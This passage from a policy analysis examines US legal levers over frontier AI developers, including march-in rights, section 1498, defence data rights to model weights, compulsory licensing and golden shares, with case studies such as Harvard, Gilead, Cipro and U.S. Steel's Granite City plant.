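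In December 2023, by contrast, NIST published draft guidance saying that agencies could consider price under two of the march-in triggers. Under the practical application trigger, an agency could ask whether a product already on the market was available at a reasonable price and on reasonable terms. Under the health or safety trigger, it could ask whether the owner was exploiting a need by charging an extreme and unjustified price, for example through a sudden increase after a disaster. The guidance would not have bound any agency, and it did not explain how to recognise an unreasonable price. Three of its eight hypothetical cases concerned drug development, but in none of those three was price a reason to march in.

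GAO analysed 51,762 comments on the draft and found that about 91% supported it. This is weaker evidence of public opinion than it sounds, because about 98% of the comments copied one of nine templates. One supportive template accounted for 82% of all comments. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 (about 64%) supported the draft.

All 52 universities that commented were opposed. Many argued that companies would avoid licensing federally funded inventions if an agency might later object to the price, and that investors would avoid start-ups built on them. Several said the damage would extend well beyond drugs. Supporters replied that a drug is not really available to people who cannot afford it.

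NIST and the other agencies revised the draft during 2024 but did not finish it, and in December 2025 NIST had no timeline for doing so. Its officials told GAO that there was too little agreement among agencies and outside groups, and that they also had to reconsider the next steps in light of the new administration's priorities. Some officials at the agencies that helped write the draft had objected from the start to including price. The Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft by October 2025, although the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, had asked it to reverse such Biden-era policies (Zhang 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*).

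Even if NIST had finished the guidance, it would have done little for AI safety, because it was about products that cost too much. But one less noticed part, on the public use trigger, could have helped. It suggested that agencies check whether an owner had made an invention available to everyone who needed it to comply with a federal regulation. This would support using march-in alongside a safety-testing rule, as described earlier.

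### The move against Harvard's patents

On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the government was starting the march-in process. He announced an "immediate comprehensive review" of Harvard's federally funded research. He alleged that the university had failed to report inventions and claim ownership on time, to give preference to US industry, and to take effective steps toward practical application. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) quotes the letter.

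MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter threatened both to license Harvard's patents to third parties under section 203 and to take ownership under section 202 where Harvard had missed the reporting deadlines. Only the licensing would be march-in. An agency needs only a paperwork failure to take ownership, and regulators removed a time limit on that power during Trump's first term, according to Patel and Yoon's *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents*.

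Lutnick named no patent that Harvard had misused. He gave the university until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal funding, with its current use and licensing terms. Commerce also may not have held the march-in right for many of Harvard's patents. That right belongs to the agency that funded the research, and many of the patents come from the medical school, where the funder is more likely to be HHS.

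The letter arrived during a much larger dispute. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the administration demanded federal oversight of the university's hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard refused, and the government used a wide range of other powers against it. By August the two sides were discussing a settlement, and Trump wanted a large payment. In *Data shows Harvard-led breakthroughs fueling private innovation* (Ritti, 2025), a Harvard spokesperson called the patent review "yet another retaliatory effort" and said the university was fully committed to complying with the Act.

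Outside experts also doubted the stated purpose. Lisa Ouellette, the Stanford law professor who co-wrote the study of drug patents described earlier, told Higher Ed Dive that the government had offered no legal theory and seemed to have a political motive. She was unsure that the move would hurt Harvard much, because many universities make no money from their patents. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which supports march-in for overpriced or scarce drugs, thought the letter was too vague to be a proper use of the law.

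Lutnick also had a financial aim. In September he said that the government should receive half the profit from patents that universities obtain through federally funded research. Bayh-Dole gives the government no such share. He also said that he planned to write to the University of California next.

By February 2026, six months after the letter, no agency had marched in. But the letter showed that an official can threaten march-in without identifying an invention, an unmet need or a company that wants a licence. The statute limits what an agency can order much more than it limits why an agency can open an inquiry. For example, a frontier developer that had quarrelled with the administration over military contracts could face a review of its federally funded patents for reasons unrelated to safety. If developers come to see march-in as political punishment, they will have another reason to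 avoid federal funding for their research, which would leave the government with fewer rights over it.

### Why agencies have never marched in

Defenders of the refusals say that the statute is narrow and that no petition has met its conditions. The statute's narrow reach explains why there have been so few good candidates. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* finds that very little of NIH's spending on research behind new drugs leads to patents that the Act covers. But Xtandi was one of the 18 drugs in Ouellette and Sampat's sample whose patents were all open to march-in, and the agencies refused to march in on it too.

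The price-based requests failed because NIH decided that a drug on general sale met the Act's standard of "reasonable terms". That reading is defensible, but no court has tested it, and Congress may have intended a broader standard. A presentation by PORTAL, a research programme on drug regulation, quotes a Senate committee's statement that march-in would ensure "that no adverse effects result" from letting contractors keep their patents. A committee report is not law, but an agency that wanted to act could have relied on it.

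Slow procedure only partly explains why agencies have refused march-in requests. HHS cited it in 2023, and the Ventana case, with its 30 months of fact-finding, shows that the concern is real. But NIH turned down the petitions of 1997, 2004, 2010 and 2016 within four to eight months, without starting the formal process. The prospect of delay can discourage an agency from starting, but these agencies had mostly concluded that the petitions didn't merit a proceeding.

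There is more evidence that agencies refused requests for fear of deterring investment. When a Thai organisation asked HHS in 1999 about the price of an HIV drug that NIH scientists had invented, an FDA official replied that exclusive rights had been an important stimulus to new treatments. The same concern led some agency officials to oppose the 2023 guidance, and it dominated the universities' comments. Nobody knows how much march-in would deter investment, and ASPE (2024), the policy research office of HHS, points out that there is little direct evidence because no agency has ever marched in. The fear can explain the refusals even if it is exaggerated.

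Agencies may also avoid march-in to stay on good terms with the universities and companies they fund. They depend on these institutions for research, and an appeal ends up with the official who made the original decision, which does not inspire confidence. But this evidence is circumstantial, and NIH was willing to press both Johns Hopkins and Mount Sinai over their injunctions. *The mouse that trolled* describes how NIH also used a different legal power to protect researchers in a dispute over a gene patent that was obstructing Alzheimer's research, though that power covered only government contractors. These episodes suggest that NIH preferred milder tools, perhaps to preserve good relations or perhaps because it believed they worked better.

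The record best supports the view that NIH refused march-in requests because of both its reading of the statute and its concern for investment. In the Fabrazyme case, it also had good reason to think that a licence would not solve the shortage. A faster procedure alone would therefore be unlikely to change the outcome. An agency would also need grounds for march-in that could apply to a product already on the market, and a remedy that it expected to work.

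## Other public rights in technology: licences, data rights and compulsory licensing

A government that only wants to use a federally funded invention itself does not need to march in, because it keeps a free (paid-up) licence to use the invention anywhere in the world or have others do so on its behalf. The owner cannot revoke this licence, but can still use the invention and license it to others. An agency can rely on the licence without a trigger, a hearing or any finding against the owner.

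The government can use its own licence to a funded invention by hiring someone to make the product, which requires no enforcement. The law firm Sterne Kessler calls march-in the government's only real means of enforcing its rights in such an invention, and that may be so when the aim is to get the invention to another company. The Xtandi petitioners proposed that the government use its licence for federal health programmes, but NIH refused, so agencies can be as reluctant to use the licence as they are to march in.

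The paid-up licence covers the same inventions as march-in rights, and a frontier developer may have very few of them. The licence would be useful for government testing. If a federal grant had paid for the backdoor test described earlier, a government laboratory could run it without permission from the university or Company A, but the laboratory would still need access to a model to test.

### Section 1498: using any patent and paying later

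Section 1498 of title 28 covers every US patent, including patents on privately funded inventions. If the government uses an invention without a licence, the owner can sue only the government, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". No court can order the use to stop. The same protection extends to a contractor that uses the invention for the government with the government's authorisation or consent.

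*A Prescription for Excessive Drug Pricing* (Brennan, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2016) traces the law to 1910, when Congress first gave patent owners a way to seek compensation for such use. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that the law did not protect contractors. Congress amended the law within months, at the request of Franklin Roosevelt, then acting navy secretary, so that companies could supply the war effort without fear of being sued.

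The government has used this power, although Sterne Kessler states that it never has. From the late 1950s, federal agencies bought patented drugs from unlicensed suppliers because they were cheaper. The Defense Department bought the antibiotic tetracycline from an Italian company for 72% less than the patent holder, Pfizer, charged. Brennan and colleagues cite an estimate that the military's medical supply agency bought about fifty drugs this way in one three-year period and saved $21 million. Patent owners tended to settle, and in one case the government paid a royalty of 2% of the patented price. The drug purchases declined in the 1970s for reasons that remain unclear, but agencies have since relied on the section for electronic passports, genetically altered mice and the clean-up of hazardous waste.

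O'Connor (2019), who opposes using section 1498 to control drug prices, accepts that the Defense Department relied on it for medicines, but objects that the department was buying them for its own use and that none of these cases involved supplying drugs to the public. This limit would matter for AI too. The government could hire a contractor to run a patented safety test on its behalf, regardless of who had funded the invention. It would have more difficulty protecting Company B if Company B ran the test on its own commercial models, because the company would mostly be acting for itself. An agency might still argue that safety testing it had requested also served the government, since in 2009 the Treasury used the section to shield private banks running patented software to detect fraudulent cheques.

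### The Cipro threat of 2001

After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, the government wanted a large stockpile of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which Bayer sold as Cipro. Senator Charles Schumer urged it to buy generic versions under section 1498. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first refused and said breaking the patent would be illegal. But by late October, Bayer had agreed to greatly increase production and charge the government 95 cents or less per pill, down from $1.83.

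Morten and Duan (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?*, compare three accounts of what changed Bayer's mind. Most commentators say Thompson threatened to use section 1498. Alex Azar, then Thompson's general counsel, said Thompson made no such threat but did tell Bayer he was willing to ask Congress for authority to buy generics. Bayer's chief executive said the negotiation took under ten minutes and involved no threat. Morten and Duan favour the majority account, partly because Bayer later told investors that the US and Canadian governments had contemplated compulsory licensing. Thompson's public remarks at the time were about going to Congress, which fits Azar's version better. It is hard to believe that Bayer felt no pressure, but the episode is weaker evidence of section 1498's influence than many summaries suggest.

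Section 1498 is much faster than march-in, because the government can start using an invention at once and leave a court to decide the price. But in the Cipro case, the government could have bought the same pill from another manufacturer, whereas a frontier model has no generic version to buy. Morten and Duan find that governments often used patents in wartime to increase supply and speed up development. A government worried about a dangerous model may instead want to limit its supply or delay it.

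### Data rights in defence contracts

Patent rights do not cover weights that a developer keeps secret, but a contract can. The Pentagon's standard clause for software, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), bases the government's rights mainly on who paid for its development. Commercial software follows different rules, shown for comparison in the last row of the table.

| Who paid | What the government may do | What this could mean for model weights |
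|---|---|---|
| Government only | **Unlimited rights:** use, change or disclose the software for any purpose, and let others do so | Retrain the model, give it to another company or publish it |
| Government and company | **Government purpose rights:** use it freely within government, and let outsiders use it for government work. After five years, or another agreed period, these become unlimited rights | Retrain the model, or have a competing contractor do so under a confidentiality agreement |
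| Company only | **Restricted rights:** run it on one computer at a time, with limited copying, changes and sharing | Run and adapt a delivered copy, with little freedom to share it |
| Any, if the software is commercial | Usually whatever the company's commercial licence allows | Depends on the licence |

The clause does not mention model weights, and they fit its definitions awkwardly. It defines software to include algorithms, formulae and material that would allow someone to recreate a program, but excludes databases, which it defines as collections of recorded data. A file of numbers learned in training could arguably be software or a database. The restriction to one computer at a time also makes little sense for a large model that runs on many processors.

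A frontier developer would probably rely on the commercial rules. Evans and Conroy (2024) explain in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that software can qualify as commercial if the company has sold, licensed or offered it to the public, and can keep that status after minor changes for a government customer. A developer that sells access to a model for general use therefore has a good argument that the Pentagon should accept its ordinary licence.

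The government's claim is stronger if the developer retrains the model under a government contract. The company generally has to prove that it paid for the software itself, and the Pentagon applies this test to the smallest part that can practicably be separated, such as a single subroutine. This works for ordinary code, but a developer that trains a neural network on new data may be unable to show which parts of the network changed. Evans and Conroy suggest that contractors protect themselves by supplying only fixed models or doing all updates outside the contract. They also warn that a broad government right to audit a system for vulnerabilities can count as delivery of a dataset, which may give the government rights in it. A developer might therefore resist a safety audit to protect its data. An audit agreement could avoid this by stating that inspection gives the government no right to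 reuse what it sees.

The Pentagon wants these rights partly because of its experience with aircraft. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) quotes a 2006 GAO report on the C-17 transport plane. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain the plane at government depots, but it had not acquired rights to the necessary technical data, and some suppliers refused to provide it. GAO advised securing these rights early in a purchase, when the government has the most bargaining power.

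In August 2025 the Pentagon applied this lesson to AI in guidance for its contracting staff. The guidance tells them to plan how to secure rights to training data and model weights if a programme will retrain models or move them between systems. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen-page guidance and criticises it for not settling who would control retraining. A government with the weights could make its copy of a model safer, but it could also remove the developer's safeguards. Trope gives the example of a model built for aerial reconnaissance that the military retrains to select targets for an armed drone, despite a contract that forbids this.

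A legal right to the weights is also of little use without a copy. If the government buys AI as a service, the model stays with the developer, and the government may be unable to inspect or change it directly. If the developer delivers the weights, there is another copy to protect from theft. Even unlimited rights would not let the government control the original model, because the clause grants a non-exclusive licence and the contractor keeps all rights not granted.

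### Other transaction agreements

Many AI companies work with the Pentagon under other transaction agreements. These fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, so the two sides can leave out all the terms above and negotiate their own intellectual property terms. The government could receive the model's weights, or only access to a chatbot. The agreement could also require the developer to test a model before release and report incidents.

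This freedom can help a cautious developer. Trope explains that standard defence contracts oblige a company to keep working during a dispute, and that stopping could breach the contract. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model might therefore be unable to pause work without legal risk. An other transaction agreement can omit that obligation or give the developer an express right to suspend the model.

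The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers are of this kind, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that OpenAI received its award in June and the other three companies in July. Public accounts give the value, length and general purpose of the agreements, but little detail about who may hold, copy or retrain the models. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic concerned limits on how the government could use the company's models, so such agreements can restrain the government as well as the developer.

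The rights in joint work with the national laboratories are also hard to establish from public documents, because the Genesis Mission's sample contract leaves them to separate agreements. Ouellette and Sampat point out that inventions from the government's own laboratories, such as those at NIH, come under the Stevenson-Wydler Act, so the ordinary march-in right does not apply. For joint research, that Act lets a federal laboratory give its partner the patent or an exclusive licence. The government keeps a free licence for its own use and can require further licensing in exceptional circumstances, including unmet health or safety needs. That power resembles march-in and is weak as a safety measure for the same reason. Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the rights also depend on their operating contracts.

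### Compulsory licensing for nuclear power and clean air

Congress has also written compulsory licensing into laws on hazardous technology. Morten and Duan list the Atomic Energy Commission's power to use and license patents among the alternatives to section 1498. Under section 153 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to nuclear materials or atomic energy. It could then use the invention and license it to others, and the owner was entitled to a reasonable royalty. The section covers only patents applied for before September 1979, so it has no practical use today.

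Section 308 of the Clean Air Act allows the Attorney General to ask a federal court to order a licence for a patented technology that a company needs to meet certain emission standards. The company must have no reasonable alternative and be unable to reasonably get a licence itself. The government must also show that the lack of a licence could substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. Neither section is known to have produced a licence, so they provide little evidence of how well such powers work.

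Section 308 is still a useful model because it pairs a licensing power with a safety rule. Lawmakers might pair march-in with a rule on testing AI models in the same way, or they could attach a power like Section 308's to that rule. Unlike march-in, such a power would cover safety techniques that companies had developed with their own money.

Section 153 could make nuclear technology more widely available, but other parts of the Atomic Energy Act controlled the danger. One bans disclosing certain information about nuclear weapons. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) think the government is somewhat unlikely to use that ban to oversee AI without new legislation. They also conclude that existing US powers, taken together, could not support a full system for licensing frontier models.

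### When the government owns the patent: the Gilead case

The government can own a patent outright, usually because its own employees made the invention. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked on using a combination of two drugs to prevent HIV infection, and the government obtained four patents on this use. Gilead sold its drugs Truvada and, later, Descovy for HIV prevention without taking a licence.

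In 2019 the Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint against Pharmaceutical Company Gilead for Patent Infringement* accused the company of earning billions of dollars from the government's research without paying reasonable royalties. The announcement did not propose halting sales, a step that would have harmed the patients the research was meant to protect.

The government lost in May 2023, when a jury found all four patents invalid. According to Gilead (2025), another court ruled that the government had breached five contracts with the company by applying for the patents, including contracts that required the CDC to make its inventions available to the public and barred it from patenting them. The government dropped its appeal in January 2025 in a settlement that gave Gilead a licence to some current and future government patents. Fierce Pharma's *Gilead settles with US government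 in long-running patent dust-up over PrEP meds* reports that the terms were not disclosed. PrEP4All (2025), a patient advocacy group, called the decision to drop the appeal a "shocking injustice".

Gilead's dispute with the government shows how a large company can respond when the government tries to enforce a patent. Gilead challenged the patents' validity and found that the government had broken promises in old research contracts. The dispute lasted more than five years. A different patent might have survived, and one case is not enough to estimate how often the government would win.

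### The right to use and the right to stop

The paid-up licence, section 1498 and the standard data rights all give the government a right to use a technology, which lets it, or someone it chooses, do something that the owner could otherwise prevent. They do not give it a right to stop the owner from doing the same thing. The government could run a patented safety test or retrain its own copy of a model, but the developer could still train and release whatever it liked.

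A patent can give the government a right to stop others from using an invention. Suppose a government laboratory invents and patents a much cheaper way to train large models. The government could license it only to developers that agree to test their models before release, protect the weights and report incidents. Federal law lets agencies set the terms they consider appropriate when they license their own patents. If a developer breaks the terms, the government can end the licence and sue if the developer keeps using the method.

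This would work only if the patent was valid and the developer had no good alternative to the method. The government would also have to find out that the developer was using it, which could be difficult when training happens in private. Even then, a court might award money and let the use continue. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent owner seeking an order to stop the use has had to show, among other things, that money would be inadequate and that the order would not harm the public interest. The government could argue that public safety satisfies both conditions, but its case would be weaker if it had previously licensed the method to anyone who paid. A US patent would also not stop the developer from training a model abroad.

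The government may have more control over something it can keep secret, such as a valuable dataset or the weights of a model it has trained itself. It can withhold these until the developer agrees to safety terms, and it does not have to prove that a patent is valid. Evans and Conroy describe a Senate draft of July 2024 that would have barred contractors from using Pentagon data to develop AI independently. A similar restriction could allow a developer to train on government data only if it agreed to outside testing of the resulting model. The agreement would also need to cover later versions and let the government demand that the developer stop using a model that did not meet the terms. A developer that could build an equally good model without the government's data would have little reason to sign.

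## Golden shares: how the veto works and when states have used it

A golden share is the usual way for a government to gain a veto over some of a company's decisions without owning any of its technology. Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s, when it was selling state-owned companies and wanted to protect them from hostile foreign takeovers, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. (CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses.) France, Italy, Germany and Brazil have also used golden shares, but the US government had none until 2025.

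### How the share is built

A golden share gets its power from the company's charter, the founding document that sets out how the company makes decisions and what rights each class of shares carries. The company creates a class containing a single share, issues that share to the government, and then adds a clause to the charter listing decisions it may not take without the holder's written consent. The board and the other shareholders still make all other decisions.

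A contract could contain the same list, but a company that breaks a contract usually has to pay damages, and its decision often stands. If the company breaks its charter, the decision itself may be invalid, so a merger without the government's consent could have no legal effect. The charter clause also continues to bind the company when its managers or owners change. The list has to include changes to the charter, or the other shareholders could vote the clause away.

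Some golden shares are permanent, while others end on a fixed date. Several British ones had end dates because the government wanted to protect newly privatised companies only for their first few years. A single share can also carry both permanent and temporary vetoes, such as a permanent one over moving the headquarters and a temporary one over closing plants.

A government cannot use a veto to order a company to act, but drafters can partly make up for this by requiring consent for specific omissions. U.S. Steel's charter requires consent before the company reduces or delays investment that its new owner promised to make. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, considers the government's enforcement options relatively weak if the owner simply stopped spending, especially if the company were short of money by then. A golden share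 in an AI developer would have the same weakness. The government could use it to block a release much more effectively than to make the developer test carefully or protect the model weights.

### The U.S. Steel share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the sale that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, a contract with the government that sets terms for a foreign takeover.

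The full agreement is not public, but *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) summarises the terms the companies disclosed. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. U.S. citizens must hold the main management jobs and a majority of the board seats. Three independent directors form a security committee that monitors compliance and reports to both the government and the board. In addition to these promises, the golden share lets the government appoint and remove one director and veto listed decisions, but it pays no dividends, carries no other votes and cannot be transferred.

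Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the veto clause from the charter that U.S. Steel filed with the securities regulator in June 2025. The clause lists ten decisions that are subject to the veto.

| Decision that needs consent | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home outside the US | None |
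| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | Depends on the company receiving permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for other plants. Excludes temporary idling and events beyond the company's control |
| Ignoring the government's recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Buying a significant US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | None |
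| Selling steel on the spot market at an average price below 85% of a published index | Measured over any six months |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Excludes loans on commercial terms and aid for research in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 2030 |
| Making major changes to how the company sources raw materials and steel in the US | Excludes changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |

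The companies' summary also mentions a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The June clause has no separate item for this, so the veto may come from the plant closure item or the unpublished agreement. U.S. Steel has since restated its charter, so the current wording may differ.

Lawyers disagree about how new the golden share is. CFIUS has long required some companies to consult the government before closing plants, and to accept directors it has approved. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global (2025) that the share was in many ways "not that different" from this practice. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025) describes a significant departure from past practice, for two reasons. The veto covers a broad range of business decisions, while earlier ones covered a few that bore directly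 on production or supply. The government can also decide a matter beforehand as a shareholder, instead of waiting for a breach and then seeking a penalty. Plotinsky seems right about most of the individual terms, but Cravath's second point matters more for a safety right, because a fine after a dangerous release comes too late to prevent it.

The clause is also unusual in naming a person. While Donald Trump is president, he or his designee must give consent, a role that passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House told reporters that the share belonged to whoever was president, but the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) points out that the wording is specific to Trump. The charter also bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's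 management, from acting as his designee.

In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the consent rights to William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, and the board seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department. The companies had said the seat would go to an independent director. Shapiro may be independent of U.S. Steel's management, but he works for the government, which holds the veto.

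A court challenge to the share would probably fail, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the Harvard Law Review. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, courts cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of an agreement, but they would judge those terms against a threat that the government largely defines. The article supports the golden share partly because it is flexible. A fixed condition either forbids a plant closure or allows it, whereas a company can try to persuade the holder of a veto that a particular closure makes sense, though this flexibility depends on the holder listening to the right arguments.

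### Granite City

The government's first known use of the share came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. The plant had not made its own steel since 2023, when the company idled the last working blast furnace. The company promised to keep the roughly 800 workers on full pay.

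Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan and called U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow the plant to stop and Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company announced that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely".

The White House says it stopped the plan by threatening to invoke the share, and U.S. Steel had said there would be no layoffs, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025). The Harvard Law Review article, which describes this as a use of the veto that saved 800 people from losing their jobs, is therefore not quite right on either point. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the White House's account and said it had complied with the agreement throughout. The union accused it of trying to "wiggle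 out" of its commitments. The company might have argued that the plan counted as temporary idling, which the charter permits, but it gave way, so nobody had to decide what that exception meant.

The threat probably changed the decision, since the company had no other obvious reason to reverse a considered plan so quickly. It also worked much faster than a march-in proceeding could. But the plan was easy for Lutnick to detect, because a company cannot shut down a steel plant without telling its workers.

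In December 2025 U.S. Steel went further and announced that it would restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces, citing customer demand. This explanation is plausible because the golden share could not have required a restart, though the company also had a reason to please the government. If demand was already recovering in September, U.S. Steel may have lost little by giving way then.

The share has since affected relations with the union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, describes contract talks that began in July 2026. Labour scholars thought the union started with protections it would normally have to bargain for. But the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. It might also make the company more reluctant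 to raise wages, because the company has less freedom to cut investment if business turns bad. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" under a president who was not consistently on the union's side. By late November the union was backing a proposed contract, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026).

The veto over closing Granite City ends in June 2027. After that, U.S. Steel can make the decision that it abandoned in 2025.

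### Britain, Portugal and the limits in EU law

British governments often held special shares without using them to stop a sale. When BP bid for Britoil, a privatised oil company, in late 1987, ministers first said they would use their share to keep control of Britoil's board. They let the takeover proceed in early 1988, after the share had helped them win assurances from BP about how it would run the company. In 1989 the government gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, so that Ford could buy the company. A future government would be just as free to waive a safety veto.

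At a shareholders' meeting on 30 June 2010, the Portuguese government used its special shares to veto Portugal Telecom's sale of its stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile phone company, to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion. About 74% of the votes had favoured the sale. Eight days later the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case the European Commission had brought earlier, that Portugal's special rights in the company were illegal. On 28 July Portugal Telecom agreed to sell the stake for €7.5 billion and announced that it would invest in another Brazilian operator, Oi. The veto did not stop the sale, but it caused a four-week delay and may have helped to raise the price.

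The court bases its reasoning on the free movement of capital, which the EU treaties protect. A golden share can restrict that movement even if its rules apply equally to investors from every country, because people are less willing to buy into a company when a government can block a takeover or overrule the owners. A government may defend the share on grounds of public security or another important public interest, but it must show that the power goes no further than necessary and that investors can tell in advance when the government may use it. Portugal argued that it needed to protect the telephone network in a crisis, but its rules did not limit the veto to such a crisis.

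In June 2002 the court struck down France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government could refuse its approval without following any precise criteria. The same month, it upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies because the Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, had to act within strict time limits, and had to give reasons that a court could review. In 2003 the court ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting the argument that the share was an ordinary arrangement under company law. Cooley and colleagues note that European governments used golden shares less after such rulings.

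These rules would apply to a golden share in Mistral, the French AI developer, but not to one in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Belgian model is useful anywhere, because it limits both the decisions the government can block and its reasons for blocking them.

### China's 1% stakes

China provides the closest precedent for a small state share that influences how a digital product behaves. In 2020 an investor linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company, for about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million). Weibo has told its US investors that the buyer can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 a similar investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and also gained one of three board seats. According to Techdirt, TikTok has said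 the arrangement covers only the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app.

Chinese officials call these holdings special management shares. Their purpose is to control what people can read and watch. The state's power comes from the board seat and veto attached to the stake, since a 1% vote would not be enough. A state representative inside the company can also learn about a new feature while engineers are still designing it.

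It is hard to tell how much control the shares add, because China's regulators can already order a company to delete posts, fine it or remove its app from stores. Weibo censored its users long before 2020, and a company that complies after selling a 1% stake might have complied anyway. ByteDance is now a large AI developer, but the 2021 investment came before its Doubao chatbot, and public accounts of the stake are about news and video.

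An American safety share would have a different purpose, but its holder would be in a similar position. An official who can delay a model's release until it passes a security test might also try to delay it until the model gives more flattering answers about the government.

### The objection that the share invites meddling

R Street argues against OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake because it expects any government with a special position in an AI company to use that position for political ends. It asks whether model outputs, content policies and deployment decisions would "bend to the whim of the executive branch". It argues that the danger is greater than with steel because people increasingly rely on AI to form their beliefs.

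R Street draws its historical evidence from three companies. It blames state ownership for Deutsche Telekom's slow investment in broadband. At Airbus, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's factories would bear job cuts. At Renault in 2015, the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding from 15% to nearly 20%, then defeated a resolution that would have kept one vote per share. R Street calls these holdings golden shares, but all three were ordinary shareholdings. France had to buy more Renault stock because it had no veto over the resolution. These cases suggest that governments interfere when they own a lot of votes, but they are weak evidence about a single share that can veto only a short list of decisions.

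Granite City is a fairer example, and it supports R Street's argument. The government kept a plant running that U.S. Steel wanted to stop using, in a very politically important industry. The administration cited national security, although the company had plants elsewhere.

American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* also objects that if the government had a representative on the board of every leading developer, it could coordinate companies that ought to compete. US antitrust law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, to prevent such coordination. Some coordination might help with safety, for example if every developer would accept a delay provided that its rivals did too. But the same representatives could protect existing companies from newcomers. The think tank also worries that the government would favour companies whose profits it shares.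 This concern applies much less to a golden share that pays no dividends, which is an advantage over an equity stake.

Supporters can reply that a narrow list of veto rights limits government meddling. Cravath's distinction supports this reply, because most of the items in U.S. Steel's charter have no close connection with security. A government that could veto only releasing models, moving their weights and starting very large training runs would have no say over prices, wages or office locations.

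The reply is only partly convincing, because a release is so valuable to a developer that an official could demand something unrelated in return for consent. The official need not put the demand in writing. At Granite City, a telephone call seems to have been enough. A narrow list therefore needs the other Belgian limits as well. If the holder may refuse consent only for a stated safety reason, and must defend that reason in court, it is harder to punish a developer for its politics.

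An American court might require something similar. According to the Harvard Law Review article, the U.S. Steel share is safe from constitutional challenge partly because its terms do not appear to affect any constitutional right. But an AI developer could argue that releasing a model is speech, and that a government may not demand an open-ended veto over speech in return for a favour.

### A golden share in a frontier developer

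Any such share would give the government power only over the company that issued it. The U.S. Steel share lets the government influence Nippon Steel's American business but not its plants elsewhere. Similarly, if the British government held a share in Google DeepMind's UK company, its parent, Alphabet, could train the next model through a different subsidiary. To prevent this, the share would have to be in whichever company controls the weights and the computing power, and the clause would have to cover everything its subsidiaries do.

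The trigger is harder to write for AI research, which is continuous, than for a plant closure, which is one decision with a date. Developers run many small experiments before a large training run, and they may pause the run, change the method and resume. They often build a new model from the weights of an older one. Staff may use the model for months before customers see it, and the company may keep adding abilities after release. A clause that required consent to "train a dangerous model" would be useless, because nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous.

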